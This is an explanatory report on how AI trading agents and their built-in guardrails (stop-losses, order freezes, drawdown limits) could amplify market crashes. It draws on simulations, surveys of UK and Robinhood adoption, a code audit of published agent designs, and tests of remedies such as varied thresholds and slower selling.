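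In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) recommend using different models and hard caps on orders to keep trading agents from all making the same irreversible trade. Kohli's results suggest that different models would help when one of them is wrong, but wouldn't stop identical guardrails from firing in the same market fall.

Simulated bitcoin crashes provide some indirect support. *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation* (2026) simulates a market based on 66 real flash crashes. Reducing leverage in this market lowered the crash rate much more than reducing one-sided trading pressure did. Leverage leads to forced selling regardless of what traders think of bitcoin.

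### Seven past falls, with agents added

Kohli also replayed the real daily returns from seven falls and added agents that owned 10% of the market:

| Episode | Fall without agents | Change in the fall's depth, basis points | Largest agent-caused decline during the episode, basis points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, Covid-19 | 39.7% | +858 | 939 |
| 1998, failure of the hedge fund LTCM | 25.3% | +253 | 561 |
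| 2011, euro crisis | 18.8% | +178 | 343 |
| 2000–01, dot-com crash | 26.3% | +109 | 351 |
| 2018, volatility shocks | 23.2% | +88 | 312 |
| 2022, slow decline | 17.8% | −15 | 213 |
| 2008, financial crisis | 67.8% | −148 | 604 |

In 2020, the agents would have deepened the fall from 39.7% to about 48%. In 2008, they would have slightly raised the lowest point, though they pushed prices down by as much as 6% along the way.

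The difference comes from timing. In a fast crash, the market reaches its lowest point while the agents' selling is still pushing prices down. In a slow one, the agents sell early, volatility eases, and they buy back before the market reaches the bottom, so their purchases support prices when outside selling is heaviest. However, a client who had to sell in the middle of 2008 would still have received the lower price.

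The 2020 figure is probably too high as a forecast. The historical returns already reflect sales by funds with volatility targets, which may manage as much as $2 trillion by one estimate Kohli cites. The replay adds AI agents to these funds, so the extra selling would be smaller if agents replaced some of them instead. The replay also holds the rest of history fixed, although central banks might well have acted sooner if prices had fallen another 8.6 points.

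The 10% share is also a scenario, not a forecast. One of the largest digital advice platforms has $344.6 billion under advice, less than 1% of the US stock market. At a 5% share, the addition in 2020 is still 610 basis points, so the result doesn't depend on assuming the full 10%.

### One stock, one hour

Wang and Saxena simulate a much smaller event, one hour of trading in one stock whose true value is $100. Each agent starts with 300 shares and makes a decision every four minutes, with the agents' timing staggered. The agents buy, sell or hold as often as the three language models did when the researchers tested them with price changes and false news. The results were nearly the same when one of the models made the decisions live after a headline.

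When the price is below $100, value traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar of the gap. This rate determines almost all of the market's other behaviour. If somebody sells 733 shares a second, the price falls until value traders are buying at the same rate, which happens at a gap of 733/80, or about $9.20. The simulation recreates the 2010 crash this way. An outside seller sells 220,000 shares in five minutes, or about 733 a second, and the price falls 9.2% without any AI agents.

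A slower seller who spreads 120,000 shares over ten minutes sells 200 a second. The same arithmetic gives a fall of $2.50, and the simulated fall is 2.6%. In this market, the speed of selling matters far more than the total number of shares sold.

Four hundred agents hold 120,000 shares in total. If they all sold during one four-minute cycle, they would add 500 shares a second to the outside seller's 733 and deepen the price fall to about 15%. In the simulation, 400 agents that decide as DeepSeek's model does deepen it from 9.2% to 17.3%. The simulated fall is larger than the estimate partly because price impact grows as the market becomes more volatile. Without that effect, the simulated fall is 13.4%.

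The 17.3% applies only to DeepSeek's agents, which usually sell after a steep fall if their position is already losing. This behavior has the same effect as a selling guardrail, though nobody wrote one. Agents that follow Gemini deepen the crash to 10.8%, and those that follow Luna don't deepen it at all, because Luna never sold on price alone.

Model diversity helps in Wang and Saxena's market because the model determines whether an agent sells. When they mixed the three models, the price fell 12.8% instead of 17.3%, since a third of the agents no longer sold as it fell. Diversity doesn't help in Kohli's market because code determines whether agents sell, and it works the same way whichever model forms the opinions.

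When DeepSeek's agents decide every minute instead of every four, the price falls further, by 35.9%, because they sell earlier in the decline, before the value traders have had time to absorb the outside sales. When each agent has its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, the price falls 13.3%.

### Why the exchange pause didn't start

Another test replaces the outside seller with a false headline about an investigation into the company. The headline alone lowers the price by 0.1%. When 400 agents read it and sell, the price falls by about 9.6%, whichever of the three models they follow.

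Wang and Saxena added Limit Up-Limit Down, the US price band for single stocks, to their simulation and made it 5% wide. It never triggered a trading pause in 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents. The band follows the average price over the last five minutes, and the agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the average fell along with the price.

Suppose a stock slides evenly from $100 to $92 in four minutes. Its average price over the last five minutes is $96.80, and the lower limit is 5% below that, at $91.96. The stock has lost 8% without reaching the limit.

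In the simulated 2010 crash, the pause did trigger, about twice per run. With DeepSeek's agents, it reduced the fall from 17.3% to 12.9%, still well above the 9.2% fall without agents.

### What the loss limit does when it fires

Wang and Saxena then gave the agents two guardrails, both in code outside the language model. The first, an order freeze, stops an agent from sending new orders for ten minutes. It triggers when the price drops within a minute by more than three times the standard deviation of a normal one-minute change. With the market's usual noise of one cent a second, that threshold is less than 25 cents on a $100 share.

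The second guardrail, a hard limit on each account, caps the position at 300 shares and stops the agent from trading once the account has lost more than 3% of a full position, or about $900. Neither guardrail sells anything, so the owner still has the 300 shares.

With 400 DeepSeek agents, the average deepest falls are:

| Guardrail | False headline | Copy of the 2010 crash |
|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 9.2% |
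| Agents without guardrails | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause only | 8.2% | 12.9% |
| Order freeze only | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits only | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Freeze and hard limits | 1.1% | 9.2% |

The freeze works against the headline because it fires after the first few sales, while most agents still have their shares. The hard limits react later, since an agent that bought at $100 has to lose 3% first. With them, 6% of the headline runs still ended in a fall of 5% or more. In the 2010-sized crash, either guardrail brings the fall back to 9.2%, which is no smaller than it would be without agents. The outside seller still causes the crash, and the agents neither add to it nor help stop it.

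The researchers also ran the 3% limit as a stop-loss that sells. It turned 400 of 450 shocks into collapses, in which the price fell by more than half. The order freeze didn't help, because the stop-loss orders bypassed it. In the simulation of the 2010 crash, all 150 runs with both a freeze and a stop-loss ended in collapse.

Whether the price falls 17% or collapses depends largely on how fast the agents sell. An agent that waits for its language model takes up to four minutes to sell, and the value traders buy in the meantime. A stop-loss in code sells at once. Each share sold lowers the price by at least $0.0004 in this market, so selling 120,000 shares within about a second would take at least $48 off a $100 price before the value traders could respond. The speed of guardrails outside the model is therefore a serious danger if they sell, though it is an advantage if they stop the agent.

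The direction of the collapse is more reliable than its size, because price impact in this simulation is linear and rises up to fivefold in turbulent moments, and every agent has the same 3% limit. In Kohli's market, agents can sell at most one day's volume of a stock per day, which lowers a previously undisturbed price by about 2% when daily volatility is 2%. Real stop-losses probably lower the price of a thinly traded stock by more than 2% and the price of a large one by less than 50%.

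### Protection for the market or for the owner

"Loss limit" is a misleading name for a rule that stops the agent but keeps the shares, because the owner can still lose money. In the simulated crash, an owner whose agent stops at $97 holds the shares as the price falls to $90.80.

This owner does well because the price recovers within minutes. Wang and Saxena also tested a case in which the bad news was true and the stock's value dropped by 8%. Even then, owners were better off with the guardrails. Without them, the agents sold so much that the price fell about 10% below the stock's new value, and their owners ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind investors who held.

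But a single drop of 8% is the easiest kind of bad news for someone who holds. If a company's problems come out gradually and its shares fall 3% a day for two weeks, an agent that stops after the first day or two leaves the owner with a loss of about 26%. A stop-loss would get the owner out near 3%, at least if few others are selling. Kohli's drawdown control serves the same purpose less drastically, by halving the amount the client has at risk after a bad fall. Replacing guardrails that sell with guardrails that stop therefore shifts some risk from the market back to the agents' owners.

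A smaller drawback of the freeze is that its threshold is so tight that the agents' own trades sometimes trigger it on ordinary days. In an hour without a shock, it halted DeepSeek's agents 0.6 times on average, and Gemini's, which trade more, 2.4 times. Raising the threshold from three standard deviations to five reduced these averages to 0.2 and 1.5. With the higher threshold, the freeze and hard limits together still kept each fall within 1.5 points of its level without agents.

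### What would the agents have done otherwise?

The two studies start from different assumptions about an agent without guardrails:

| | Kohli | Wang and Saxena |
|---|---|---|
| An agent without guardrails | Mostly stays invested and moves money between stocks | Often sells everything after bad news or, with one model, after a fall |
| What the guardrail does | Sells | Stops trading |
| Effect on total selling | Adds to it | Reduces it |

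The results are therefore compatible. A guardrail that makes agents sell does harm when they would otherwise have held, and one that makes them stop trading helps when they would otherwise have sold. Neither simulation includes a market where the agents would have been important buyers, and a guardrail that stops them from trading could do harm there.

Wang and Saxena's robustness checks allow a rough estimate of how much a freeze could deepen a crash. With half as many value traders and no agents, the 2010-sized crash is 18.4% deep instead of 9.2%. If AI agents had supplied the missing half of the buying and a freeze stopped them all, the freeze alone would make the crash deeper than the 17.3% that DeepSeek's agents cause by selling.

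Suppose some agents are about to sell 500 shares a second into the crash, while others supply part of the value buying. If nobody freezes, the price falls by (733 + 500)/80, or about $15.40. If every agent freezes, the fall is 733/60, or about $12.20, when agents supplied a quarter of the buying, and 733/40, or about $18.30, when they supplied half. The freeze reduces the fall only if agents supply less than about 40% of the buying. That threshold is specific to this market, but a regulator would need to know whether agents usually buy or sell in a crash before requiring a freeze.

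Agents could well end up buying. In Ross and colleagues' simulation, agents with reasonable information moved the price towards its true value, so freezing them would remove traders who were correcting the price.

Human buyers and dealers might withdraw as well. Kohli tested this by increasing price impact when the market became turbulent. When impact could at most double, SLaR99 was 247 basis points. When it could triple, the agents' effect on prices grew without limit in one of three runs, which is the clearest sign in Kohli's results that the mild figures depend on buyers staying in the market.

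Buyers who withdraw may also take a long time to return. In the theoretical model from *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026), market makers leave when the capital of traders who ride the herd's orders reaches 0.51 units, and return only after it drops below 0.21. Between the two levels, the market can remain either liquid or illiquid. A ten-minute freeze that drives out market makers could therefore affect the market for much longer.

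*CrashGym* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator that separates forced selling from withdrawn bids. A leveraged trader has to sell when its collateral runs short, and a market maker reduces its offers by up to three quarters as the price falls. Before each crash, a language model chooses between making the leveraged trader sell early and placing a standing offer to buy. The better choice depends on whether forced selling or the withdrawal of bids is the stronger problem in that market.

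The model often couldn't identify the better choice from the market's state before the crash. When it could first run experiments on a copy of the market, its average shortfall from the better choice dropped by 57%, though the margin of error was wide. Real supervisors have no such copy, so they could easily freeze sellers in a market whose main problem is a lack of buyers.

### Falls that last minutes and falls that last weeks

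The order freeze lasts ten minutes, and the outside seller in the simulated 2010 crash finishes selling in five. The agents therefore wait until the selling has ended and the value traders have brought the price back. A freeze of this length is well suited to the May 2010 crash, when prices recovered within minutes.

A ten-minute freeze would do much less in Kohli's replay of 2020. Volatility stayed high for weeks, so an agent with a volatility target would still have holdings that were too large when the freeze ended, and the freeze would mostly just delay its sale. An agent with a hard loss limit would stay out of the market for longer, but in a fall like that of 2008 it might have to stay out for more than a year. Wang and Saxena's simulation ends after an hour, so it doesn't cover what happens when owners switch thousands of halted agents back on.

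Speed also affects whether a cascade begins. In the stop-loss model from *Excitability of High-Frequency Positive Feedback* (2026), a fast shock, such as the rapid spread of false information, can set off a chain of sales. This fits the arithmetic of the one-stock market, where selling 120,000 shares is nearly harmless over ten minutes but very harmful within one second.

The two studies therefore support different guardrails for different kinds of market fall. A short freeze makes sense when the cause is likely to disappear soon, such as a mistaken headline or one large order. When the cause lasts for weeks, the outcome depends on how much the agents' rules eventually require them to sell. The methods Kohli tests for spreading out those sales reduce the tail loss considerably.

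### Traders who see the selling coming

In both simulations, the other traders react mechanically and don't trade ahead of the agents' sales. In Korea's stock market in 2026, traders likely did trade ahead of forced orders and make price swings bigger.

*Preying on Leveraged ETFs* (Zhao, 2026) studies funds that promise twice a stock's daily return. A fund with $100 of investors' money and $100 of debt holds $200 of the stock. If the stock falls 10%, the holding is worth $180 and the investors' money shrinks to $80. To keep its leverage at two, the fund can hold only $160, so it has to sell $20 before the end of the day. Anyone can calculate this order in advance, just as anyone who knew an agent's volatility target could calculate its next sale.

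Suppose bad news before the opening lowers the stock by 5%, so the fund has to sell $10 at the close. Speculators sell earlier in the day and push the loss to 6%. The fund now has to sell $12, which helps push down the closing price, and the speculators buy back their shares at that low price. Their profit comes from the fund's investors.

In Zhao's model, the outcome depends on the loop gain, here the size of the funds' required trades multiplied by their price impact. Other traders absorb the predictable order and steady the market when the loop gain is small, but when it is large, trading ahead of the order becomes profitable and amplifies price swings. For SK Hynix, a Korean chipmaker, the required trades averaged 22.4% of all trading in the stock after the funds' launch in May 2026. Zhao estimates that the funds and the speculators together raised the stock's annualized volatility from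 100% to 136.7% over nine weeks.

The 100% estimate comes from a model, so it is uncertain, but the trading pattern supports the explanation. After overnight US news, SK Hynix and Samsung shares reversed about 75% of their first-day response by the next day's close. Other Korean stocks didn't, and neither did these two before the funds existed.

Slower selling isn't enough to prevent this if everyone still knows how much will be sold. Korean officials asked the funds to spread their trades over the day, but in Zhao's simulation spreading them out increases volatility, because speculators can calculate most of the order from the overnight news and trade at the opening.

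If the same logic applies to AI agents, leaving out strategic traders distorts the two studies in opposite directions. Kohli's market has a low loop gain, so informed buyers would probably absorb some of the selling and reduce the tail loss. In Wang and Saxena's thinly traded stock, 400 stop-losses at 3% would be an obvious opportunity for speculators, who might set off the collapse with a smaller shock. Speculators have much less opportunity to exploit a frozen agent, because it has no order to trade ahead of until it starts again.

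## Surveys and code audits of agents in use

In the simulated markets, agents already trade, and researchers chose their limits. In real markets, guardrails that trigger together can do damage only if agents control a lot of money, trade without waiting for a person, and have similar limits. There is some public evidence on the first two conditions and very little on the third.

### What British firms let their agents do

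The best evidence on professional use is in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms behave. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other companies responded. The detailed questions about agents were in a longer version, which 105 of them completed:

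| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% | 84 |
| Carry out actions within preset rules | 46% | 48 |
| Act with conditional autonomy, where some actions need a person's approval | 22% | 23 |
| Act with broad autonomy and little human involvement in real time | 2% | 2 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a firm can have several kinds of agent. The most common kinds help with office work and coding, so a bank whose programmers use a coding agent can count towards the 80% even if its trading desk uses no AI models. At most 9% of firms used agents to execute trades or planned to in the coming year.

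These are shares of firms, which can be very different from shares of trading. Suppose two of a hundred surveyed firms have broadly autonomous agents, so the survey result is 2%. If both are small advisers that each do 0.1% of the market's trading, agents control at most 0.2% of it, but if they are the two largest traders, with 15% each, agents could control up to 30%.

The second case looks unlikely now. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades on its own, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. But large trading firms do use conventional algorithms, and these can have automatic limits that fire together without any AI model, as happened in May 2010.

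CIO Dive cites a June report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave them autonomy. That is about 58% of all firms, compared with 2% in the British survey. Much of the difference is probably due to how the surveys define autonomy. If an agent that acts within preset rules counts as autonomous, the British figure is at least 46%.

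The British survey also relies on firms' own reports, and the regulators present the results as evidence about the participants, not the whole industry. It is still much more useful here than a single figure for "autonomy" because it separates agents that advise from agents that act.

### 150,000 retail accounts

Ordinary investors have gone further than the banks. In May 2026, Robinhood began letting customers connect their own AI agents to its trading platform. Robinhood (2026) announced on 29 September that over 150,000 customers had since opened agentic trading accounts. This is the company's own count, and it covers every account opened, whether or not an agent trades in it.

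The accounts are small. Robinhood's chief executive told investors on a call in October that the accounts held more than $250 million in total, out of nearly $400 billion on the whole platform, according to a transcript in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That is roughly $1,700 per account, about 0.06% of the platform's assets, and less than 0.001% of the US stock market. If all these agents sold everything on the same afternoon, the sales would equal about 6% of the futures order that set off the 2010 crash.

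Selling by these accounts could still disrupt a single small stock. If 1,000 of them put all their money into the same company, they would own $1.7 million of its shares. If investors normally trade $2 million of those shares a day, one shared stop-loss could trigger sales equal to most of a normal day's trading at once.

One widely repeated figure probably overstates how often agents trade on Robinhood. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, writes that agents are "transacting" on the platform nearly 30 million times a day. According to Robinhood's announcement, that is how often agents use its tools, which include sources of market data. This comes to about 200 uses per account per day, most of which are probably price checks and other research.

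The number of accounts could grow quickly. Robinhood has since built agents into its app for customers who can't connect one themselves, and Roberts estimates the potential audience at about 29 million people. Customers of eToro, Public and Coinbase can also connect agents. But even if all the money on Robinhood moved into agentic accounts, it would be less than 1% of the US stock market. At a 1% share, the agents in Kohli's simulation lowered the index by at least 62 basis points in the worst 1% of weeks.

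Robinhood's default settings matter as much as its customer numbers. A customer can limit how much the agent trades at a time, and the agent must ask for approval of each trade unless the customer turns that setting off. While it is on, the setting works as a stopping guardrail because it blocks both purchases and sales until the customer responds.

A planned feature called Loops would let an agent repeat an instruction around the clock. One of the company's examples is an agent that checks the market every morning and trades if certain conditions hold. If thousands of customers copy that example and turn off approval, their agents will check the market at about the same time of day.

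### How many suppliers?

Concentration among AI providers looks very different for consumers and for firms. Among consumers, one provider had 80.5% of chatbot use in September 2026, the figure used in Kohli's model. People who trade through an agent may choose differently, but they can also have few options. Roberts saw a demonstration in which Robinhood customers could choose between two OpenAI models and one Anthropic model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, one of the three, is free until the end of the year, which gives customers a reason to pick it.

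The law firm Lewis Silkin (2024) reports that the three largest model providers made up 44% of all the model providers that firms named in the regulators' previous survey. Two of those entries chosen at random would be the same provider less than one time in five, compared with about two times in three for chatbot users.

That comparison may already be out of date. In 2024, foundation models (large general-purpose models, including language models) made up 17% of the firms' AI uses, so most of the providers they named may have supplied something else. By 2026, generative AI accounted for 56% of reported systems. The 44% also doesn't measure spending. If a bank pays one provider £10 million and another £10,000, both count equally.

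Cloud computing is more concentrated. The three largest providers accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms named in 2024 and 79% of cloud and computing relationships in 2026. An outage at one of them could stop many agents at once and disable guardrails that run on the same servers, so a stop-loss might not sell when its owner needs it to.

Outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that the surveyed firms consider highly material. Only 24% of firms reported a deep understanding of their outside systems, and 81% rely mainly on the suppliers' assurances, according to 凤凰网. Firms that lack this understanding and rely on their suppliers may not know which default limits their systems came with.

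### What published designs leave out

The audit by Wang and Saxena is the most detailed evidence on publicly available code. They started with 127 papers on financial agents from January 2023 to March 2026 and kept the 15 that describe, in enough detail to assess, a distinct system that makes at least some decisions itself. Two human experts then rated each design using a fixed checklist.

None of the 15 papers describes a halt that works without waiting for the language model. One design, TradingAgents, takes more than 240 seconds per decision, while Wang and Saxena put an adequate reaction time for daily trading at about 10 seconds. In May 2010, the steepest part of the fall in S&P 500 futures lasted about four and a half minutes. An agent as slow as TradingAgents that had begun a decision at the start of that period would have finished near the bottom.

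Seven of the designs have public code, which the researchers audited in three independent runs. None enforces a stop-loss or a position limit outside the model. Four lack a component that their paper or documentation describes. QuantAgent's missing component was supposed to manage risk.

The lack of guardrails in the seven releases is less alarming because none of them can send an order to a market. Anyone who wants to trade with the code has to write the connection to a broker, and can add limits there. The broker may also impose limits. The audit shows that builders who copy the code don't get a guardrail with it, but it doesn't show how many add one.

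The results for the eight designs without public code are weaker still, since a paper can leave out a control that the system has. In the 63 cases where Wang and Saxena could compare paper and code, the paper and the code led to the same rating 39 times, and the differences went in both directions.

The audit is also less relevant to banks, which don't run academic code and have risk managers who enforce limits on traders' positions. It is more relevant to hobbyists and small companies that start from a free design. The most widely used of these designs has over 100,000 stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Stars are a kind of bookmark, so the count measures interest and not the number of people who trade with the design.

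Wang and Saxena cite a survey by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software, in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or protocols for reporting failures. This figure is weak evidence of how many banks can't stop a trading agent. Because of the "or", a bank with a kill switch but no reporting protocol might count towards the 72%. Banks also use AI models for many things besides trading, such as detecting fraud, and Wang and Saxena give neither the number of banks surveyed nor the wording of the question.

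The British survey suggests a similar gap between policy and practice. Of the firms that completed it, 94% had company-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring of their systems.

### From no guardrail to the same guardrail

Missing guardrails and identical guardrails create different risks. An agent without a loss limit can ruin its owner, but it sells in a falling market only if its model produces a sell order. Agents with identical limits protect their owners better, but they may all sell in the same minute.

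Copied designs could quickly take a market from one danger, agents with no loss limits, to another, agents whose identical limits trigger together. Suppose 5,000 people trade with copies of a free design that has no loss limit. After a bad month, the programmers who maintain it add a 3% stop-loss, turned on by default, and most copies are updated within a week. An auditor would now rate the design higher, but the market would have thousands of identical stop-losses.

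The choice of default would matter a lot. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, a 3% stop-loss turned most shocks into collapses, while a short freeze on orders prevented most of the damage from a false headline. A programmer who wants to fix the design for its users might well choose the stop-loss, because it limits each user's loss more.

Commercial products could also spread shared limits. The law firm Burges Salmon summarises a global survey in which about 21% of financial firms had taken agents beyond the pilot stage. It thinks most of these are probably young technology companies using ready-made financial products, which have built-in risk thresholds and other guardrails. If ten firms buy the same product and keep its 5% loss limit, they share a threshold, possibly without knowing it.

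### Is agentic trading a long way off?

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the UK financial system, considers the use of agents in systemically important functions limited so far, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). But the committee expects that wider use could amplify volatility and speed up movements of deposits and investments, even if each agent works as intended. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) adds that agents have become more sophisticated since July, and that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control groups of them.

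Professional traders are more dismissive. *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that they expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them employed for a while. Traders know their own desks well, but they also have a personal stake in this prediction. Relationships matter most when people negotiate large trades with each other, and very little when someone buys a listed stock through an app.

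The sceptics are probably right about large institutions over the next year, since the survey and the big trading firms' reported policies both support their view. Their view is less reliable for retail trading, where Robinhood went from no agentic accounts to 150,000 in about four months.

### The missing thresholds

None of these figures shows where agents' thresholds are set. Robinhood's customers set their own limits, but its announcement doesn't include the values they choose. The 15% drawdown limit in Kohli's market and the 3% loss limit in Wang and Saxena's are assumptions. One real example is the crypto fleet that Barton and colleagues studied, which exits after a 2% loss, but that is a single laboratory's setting and doesn't show what thousands of other owners have chosen.

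Adoption figures help estimate the agents' share of the market in Kohli's formula for the loop gain, but not how much of the agents' wealth follows a selling rule or how strongly that rule reacts.

These unknowns can matter more than everything the surveys measure, because agents with the same number of accounts and the same amount of money can sell very different amounts. Suppose Robinhood's agents have all $250 million in one index fund, bought at the same price, and the fund falls 10%. If every agent has a 10% stop-loss, they sell $225 million. If their stop-losses are spread evenly between zero and 50%, a fifth of them are triggered and the agents sell $45 million. If every sale needs the owner's approval, they sell nothing until the owners respond.

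## Tests of remedies, and what regulators propose

Spreading out the stop-losses in the Robinhood example cut the agents' sales by four-fifths. Kohli tested varied settings and several other remedies in the simulated market of savings agents. Each test compared two simulations with the same clients and underlying returns, so chance differences in market conditions couldn't make a remedy look effective. Agents owned 5% of the market in every run.

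Tail loss in these tests is SLaR99, the price fall that the agents' own trades cause in the worst 1% of five-day periods. Client welfare is the average yearly return after trading costs, minus a penalty for risk that is larger for more cautious clients. For example, a 6% return with 12% volatility counts as about 3.1% for a client with a risk aversion of 4, because the penalty is 4/2 × 0.12², or about 2.9%.

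| Remedy | Change in tail loss | Change in client welfare, basis points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Varied guardrail settings | −52% (±6) | −2 (±28) |
| Selling spread over 5 days | −24% (±6) | +40 (±13) |
| Selling spread over 10 days | −36% (±10) | +54 (±53) |
| Loose cap on agents' trading | −27% (±9) | −3 (±27) |
| Medium cap | −35% (±4) | 0 (±21) |
| Tight cap | −59% (±8) | +58 (±112) |
| Varied settings, 5-day selling and medium cap | −63% (±4) | +36 (±34) |
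| Ten equal model providers | 0% (±5) | +3 (±22) |
| Opinions tailored more closely to each client | +6% (±3) | +41 (±13) |
| Strong random noise in opinions | +12% (±4) | −226 (±26) |

Varying only the agents' settings (their volatility targets, drawdown thresholds and the decay factor, which sets how quickly past volatility loses weight) achieves most of what the combination does. Adding model providers doesn't help, which is consistent with Kohli's earlier runs on concentration. Random noise makes things worse because agents trade constantly. At the strongest noise setting, they replace their portfolios about 11 times a year, and their clients pay for the trading.

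The cap limits agents' trading once their combined orders pass a set share of the day's volume. The medium version starts at 20% of volume and then allows only 10%. The tight version starts at 10% and is active on 54% of days, too often for an emergency measure. The medium cap is active on 15% of days by itself, but on only 0.7% when agents also have varied settings and spread their selling over five days.

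A cap on agents' sales delays the protection that clients wanted from their guardrails. A day's trading in this market is about 0.4% of its total value, so a cap of 10% of volume lets agents sell 0.04% of the market per day. Agents that own 5% of the market and want to sell a tenth of their holdings would need more than 12 trading days.

Kohli concludes that the combination has no measurable cost to clients. That is fair, but the test could have missed a moderate cost. When Kohli repeated it under 14 other assumptions, the estimated change in welfare ranged from −103 to +273 basis points a year, with wide margins of error. A client who has to withdraw money during a crash could also suffer a large loss that doesn't show up in the average.

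The reduction in tail loss is more robust, staying between 59% and 70% under all 14 assumptions. In the replay of 2020 with agents at a 10% share, the combination cuts the extra fall from 858 to 252 basis points, though with a margin of error of 263. When a false reading of the news reaches every provider, the combination cuts the resulting fall from 122 to 64 basis points.

Part of the gain from ten-day selling comes from how Kohli measures tail loss. SLaR99 covers five-day periods, and a ten-day sale is only half finished after five days. Under the model's square-root rule with steady volatility, spreading one sale over ten days reduces the worst five-day fall by about a third but the total fall by only about a tenth. In the seven historical replays, the combination also lowers the largest decline that agents cause at any point, a measure without the five-day limit, by 62% on average.

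### Matching the remedy to the guardrail

Slower selling seems likely to work best for volatility targets. Suppose agents' sales lower the price by 5%. A one-day fall adds 5² = 25 to the sum of squared returns used to estimate volatility, while five daily falls of 1% add only 5 × 1² = 5. The total loss, which triggers drawdown controls, is about 5% either way.

Kohli derives this result for a simplified market, then finds the opposite in the full simulation. When every agent has a volatility target, varied settings reduce tail loss by 65%, while five-day selling reduces it by 19%. When every agent has a drawdown control, five-day selling reduces tail loss by 34%, and varied settings have no clear effect (8%, with a margin of error of 12 percentage points).

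The simplified market includes only the volatility that agents cause. In the full simulation, volatility rises mostly because of outside events that every agent sees, and slower selling can't change those events. Varied targets can change how agents respond, so that some start selling when market volatility reaches 15% and others only at 25% or 30%.

A drawdown control, by contrast, sells half of a client's risky holdings at once. Spreading that sale over several days gives new buyers time to arrive, so the price falls less and triggers fewer of the other clients' controls. Varying the thresholds adds little because clients with different amounts in shares already reach a 15% loss at different market levels. Thousands of agents that bought one stock at about the same price would reach that loss at about the same time, so varying their thresholds would probably help more.

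### Why would anyone accept a different limit?

Electrical engineers have dealt with a similar problem. Europe's power grid runs at 50 hertz, and the frequency rises when supply exceeds demand. German rules once required small solar systems to disconnect at 50.2 hertz. By about 2011 there were so many of these systems that a simultaneous shutdown on a sunny day could have removed more power than the grid's reserves could replace. From 2012, Germany required many owners to reset their inverters, the devices that connect panels to the grid, to disconnect at staggered frequencies between 50.3 and 51.5 hertz. New inverters instead reduce their output gradually as the frequency rises. The comparison with markets is imperfect because an investor might gain by selling before others do, while a solar owner gains nothing by disconnecting early.

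How much an investor gains depends on what the market does next. Suppose Ana and Ben each have $100,000 in shares. Ana's drawdown control sells half of her shares after a 12% loss, and Ben's does the same after 18%. If the market falls 40%, Ana ends with $74,000 and Ben with $71,000. If it falls 15% and then fully recovers, Ben never sells and still has $100,000. Ana sells near the bottom, misses half of the recovery and ends with $94,000.

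The earlier limit isn't always better, so a broker could defend assigning limits at random before anyone knows what the market will do. The arrangement would fail if clients could change their limits during a crash, because those who expected a further fall would all choose earlier ones. Clients would also have to accept that two people who give identical answers to a risk questionnaire can get different protection. Kohli recognises this conflict but argues that every client would still have a limit.

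Some settings are easier to vary fairly between clients. A questionnaire can't determine whether a client's volatility estimate should have a decay factor of 0.94 or 0.97, so a broker could assign different values without giving any client an obviously wrong one. A broker could also give every client the same limit but start their sales on different days.

Firms are unlikely to create enough variety by themselves. Wagner's 2011 article *Systemic Liquidation Risk and the Diversity–Diversification Trade-Off* explains a similar problem with portfolios. Spreading money over more assets lowers an investor's own risk, but it makes the portfolio more like other investors' portfolios, so they are all more likely to have to sell the same assets at the same time. An investor who foresees this has some reason to hold different assets, but not enough, because a joint sale also lowers the price for other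 investors, and the investor has no reason to take those investors' losses into account.

Beale, Rand and colleagues made a related argument about banks in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (2011). Suppose there are two banks and two independent types of loan. Each type has an 8% chance of a moderate loss and a 2% chance of a severe one. A bank that holds only one type fails after a loss of either size. A bank that holds half of each fails if one type has a severe loss or both have moderate ones.

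| | Chance that a given bank fails | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Each bank holds a different type | 10% | 1% |
| Both banks hold half of each | 4.6% | 4.6% |

Each bank prefers the mixture, but a regulator who mainly fears that both will fail prefers the banks to differ from each other. A broker choosing a loss limit may face similar pressure to match competitors. If most of them use 15%, that limit is the easiest to defend to a client who complains.

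#### Limits that others can see, and limits too close together

A speculator who knows the agents' limits can earn less when those limits vary, because a small push on the price triggers only a few agents. In the earlier example of 100 agents, a speculator made about $5 a unit when every limit was at 5%, but the same trade would make only about $1 if the limits ranged from 2.1% to 12%. Slower selling is more exposed to speculators, since anyone who spots the first day of a five-day sale can sell ahead of the other four. Zhao's results for Korean funds suggest that such traders, whom Kohli's model leaves out, could cancel some of the benefit.

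Varied limits can also trigger one another in a chain if they are too close together, as in case C of the same example. When agents' thresholds are evenly spread, they sell equal amounts and each sale moves the price equally, the loop gain is the total price fall they can cause divided by the range of their thresholds. In a small cryptocurrency where agents could lower the price by 20 points, limits would have to run from, say, 5% to beyond 25% to keep the loop gain below 1, and few clients would want a limit above 25%. A rule requiring every broker to vary its limits by a point or two could therefore do more harm than good in a thin market.

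### Pooling totals without revealing trades

To choose a wide enough range, someone has to know how much agents on all platforms might sell together. Platforms don't want to show each other their clients' trades, but Kohli points out that the necessary statistics are all sums, which platforms can calculate jointly without revealing their own figures.
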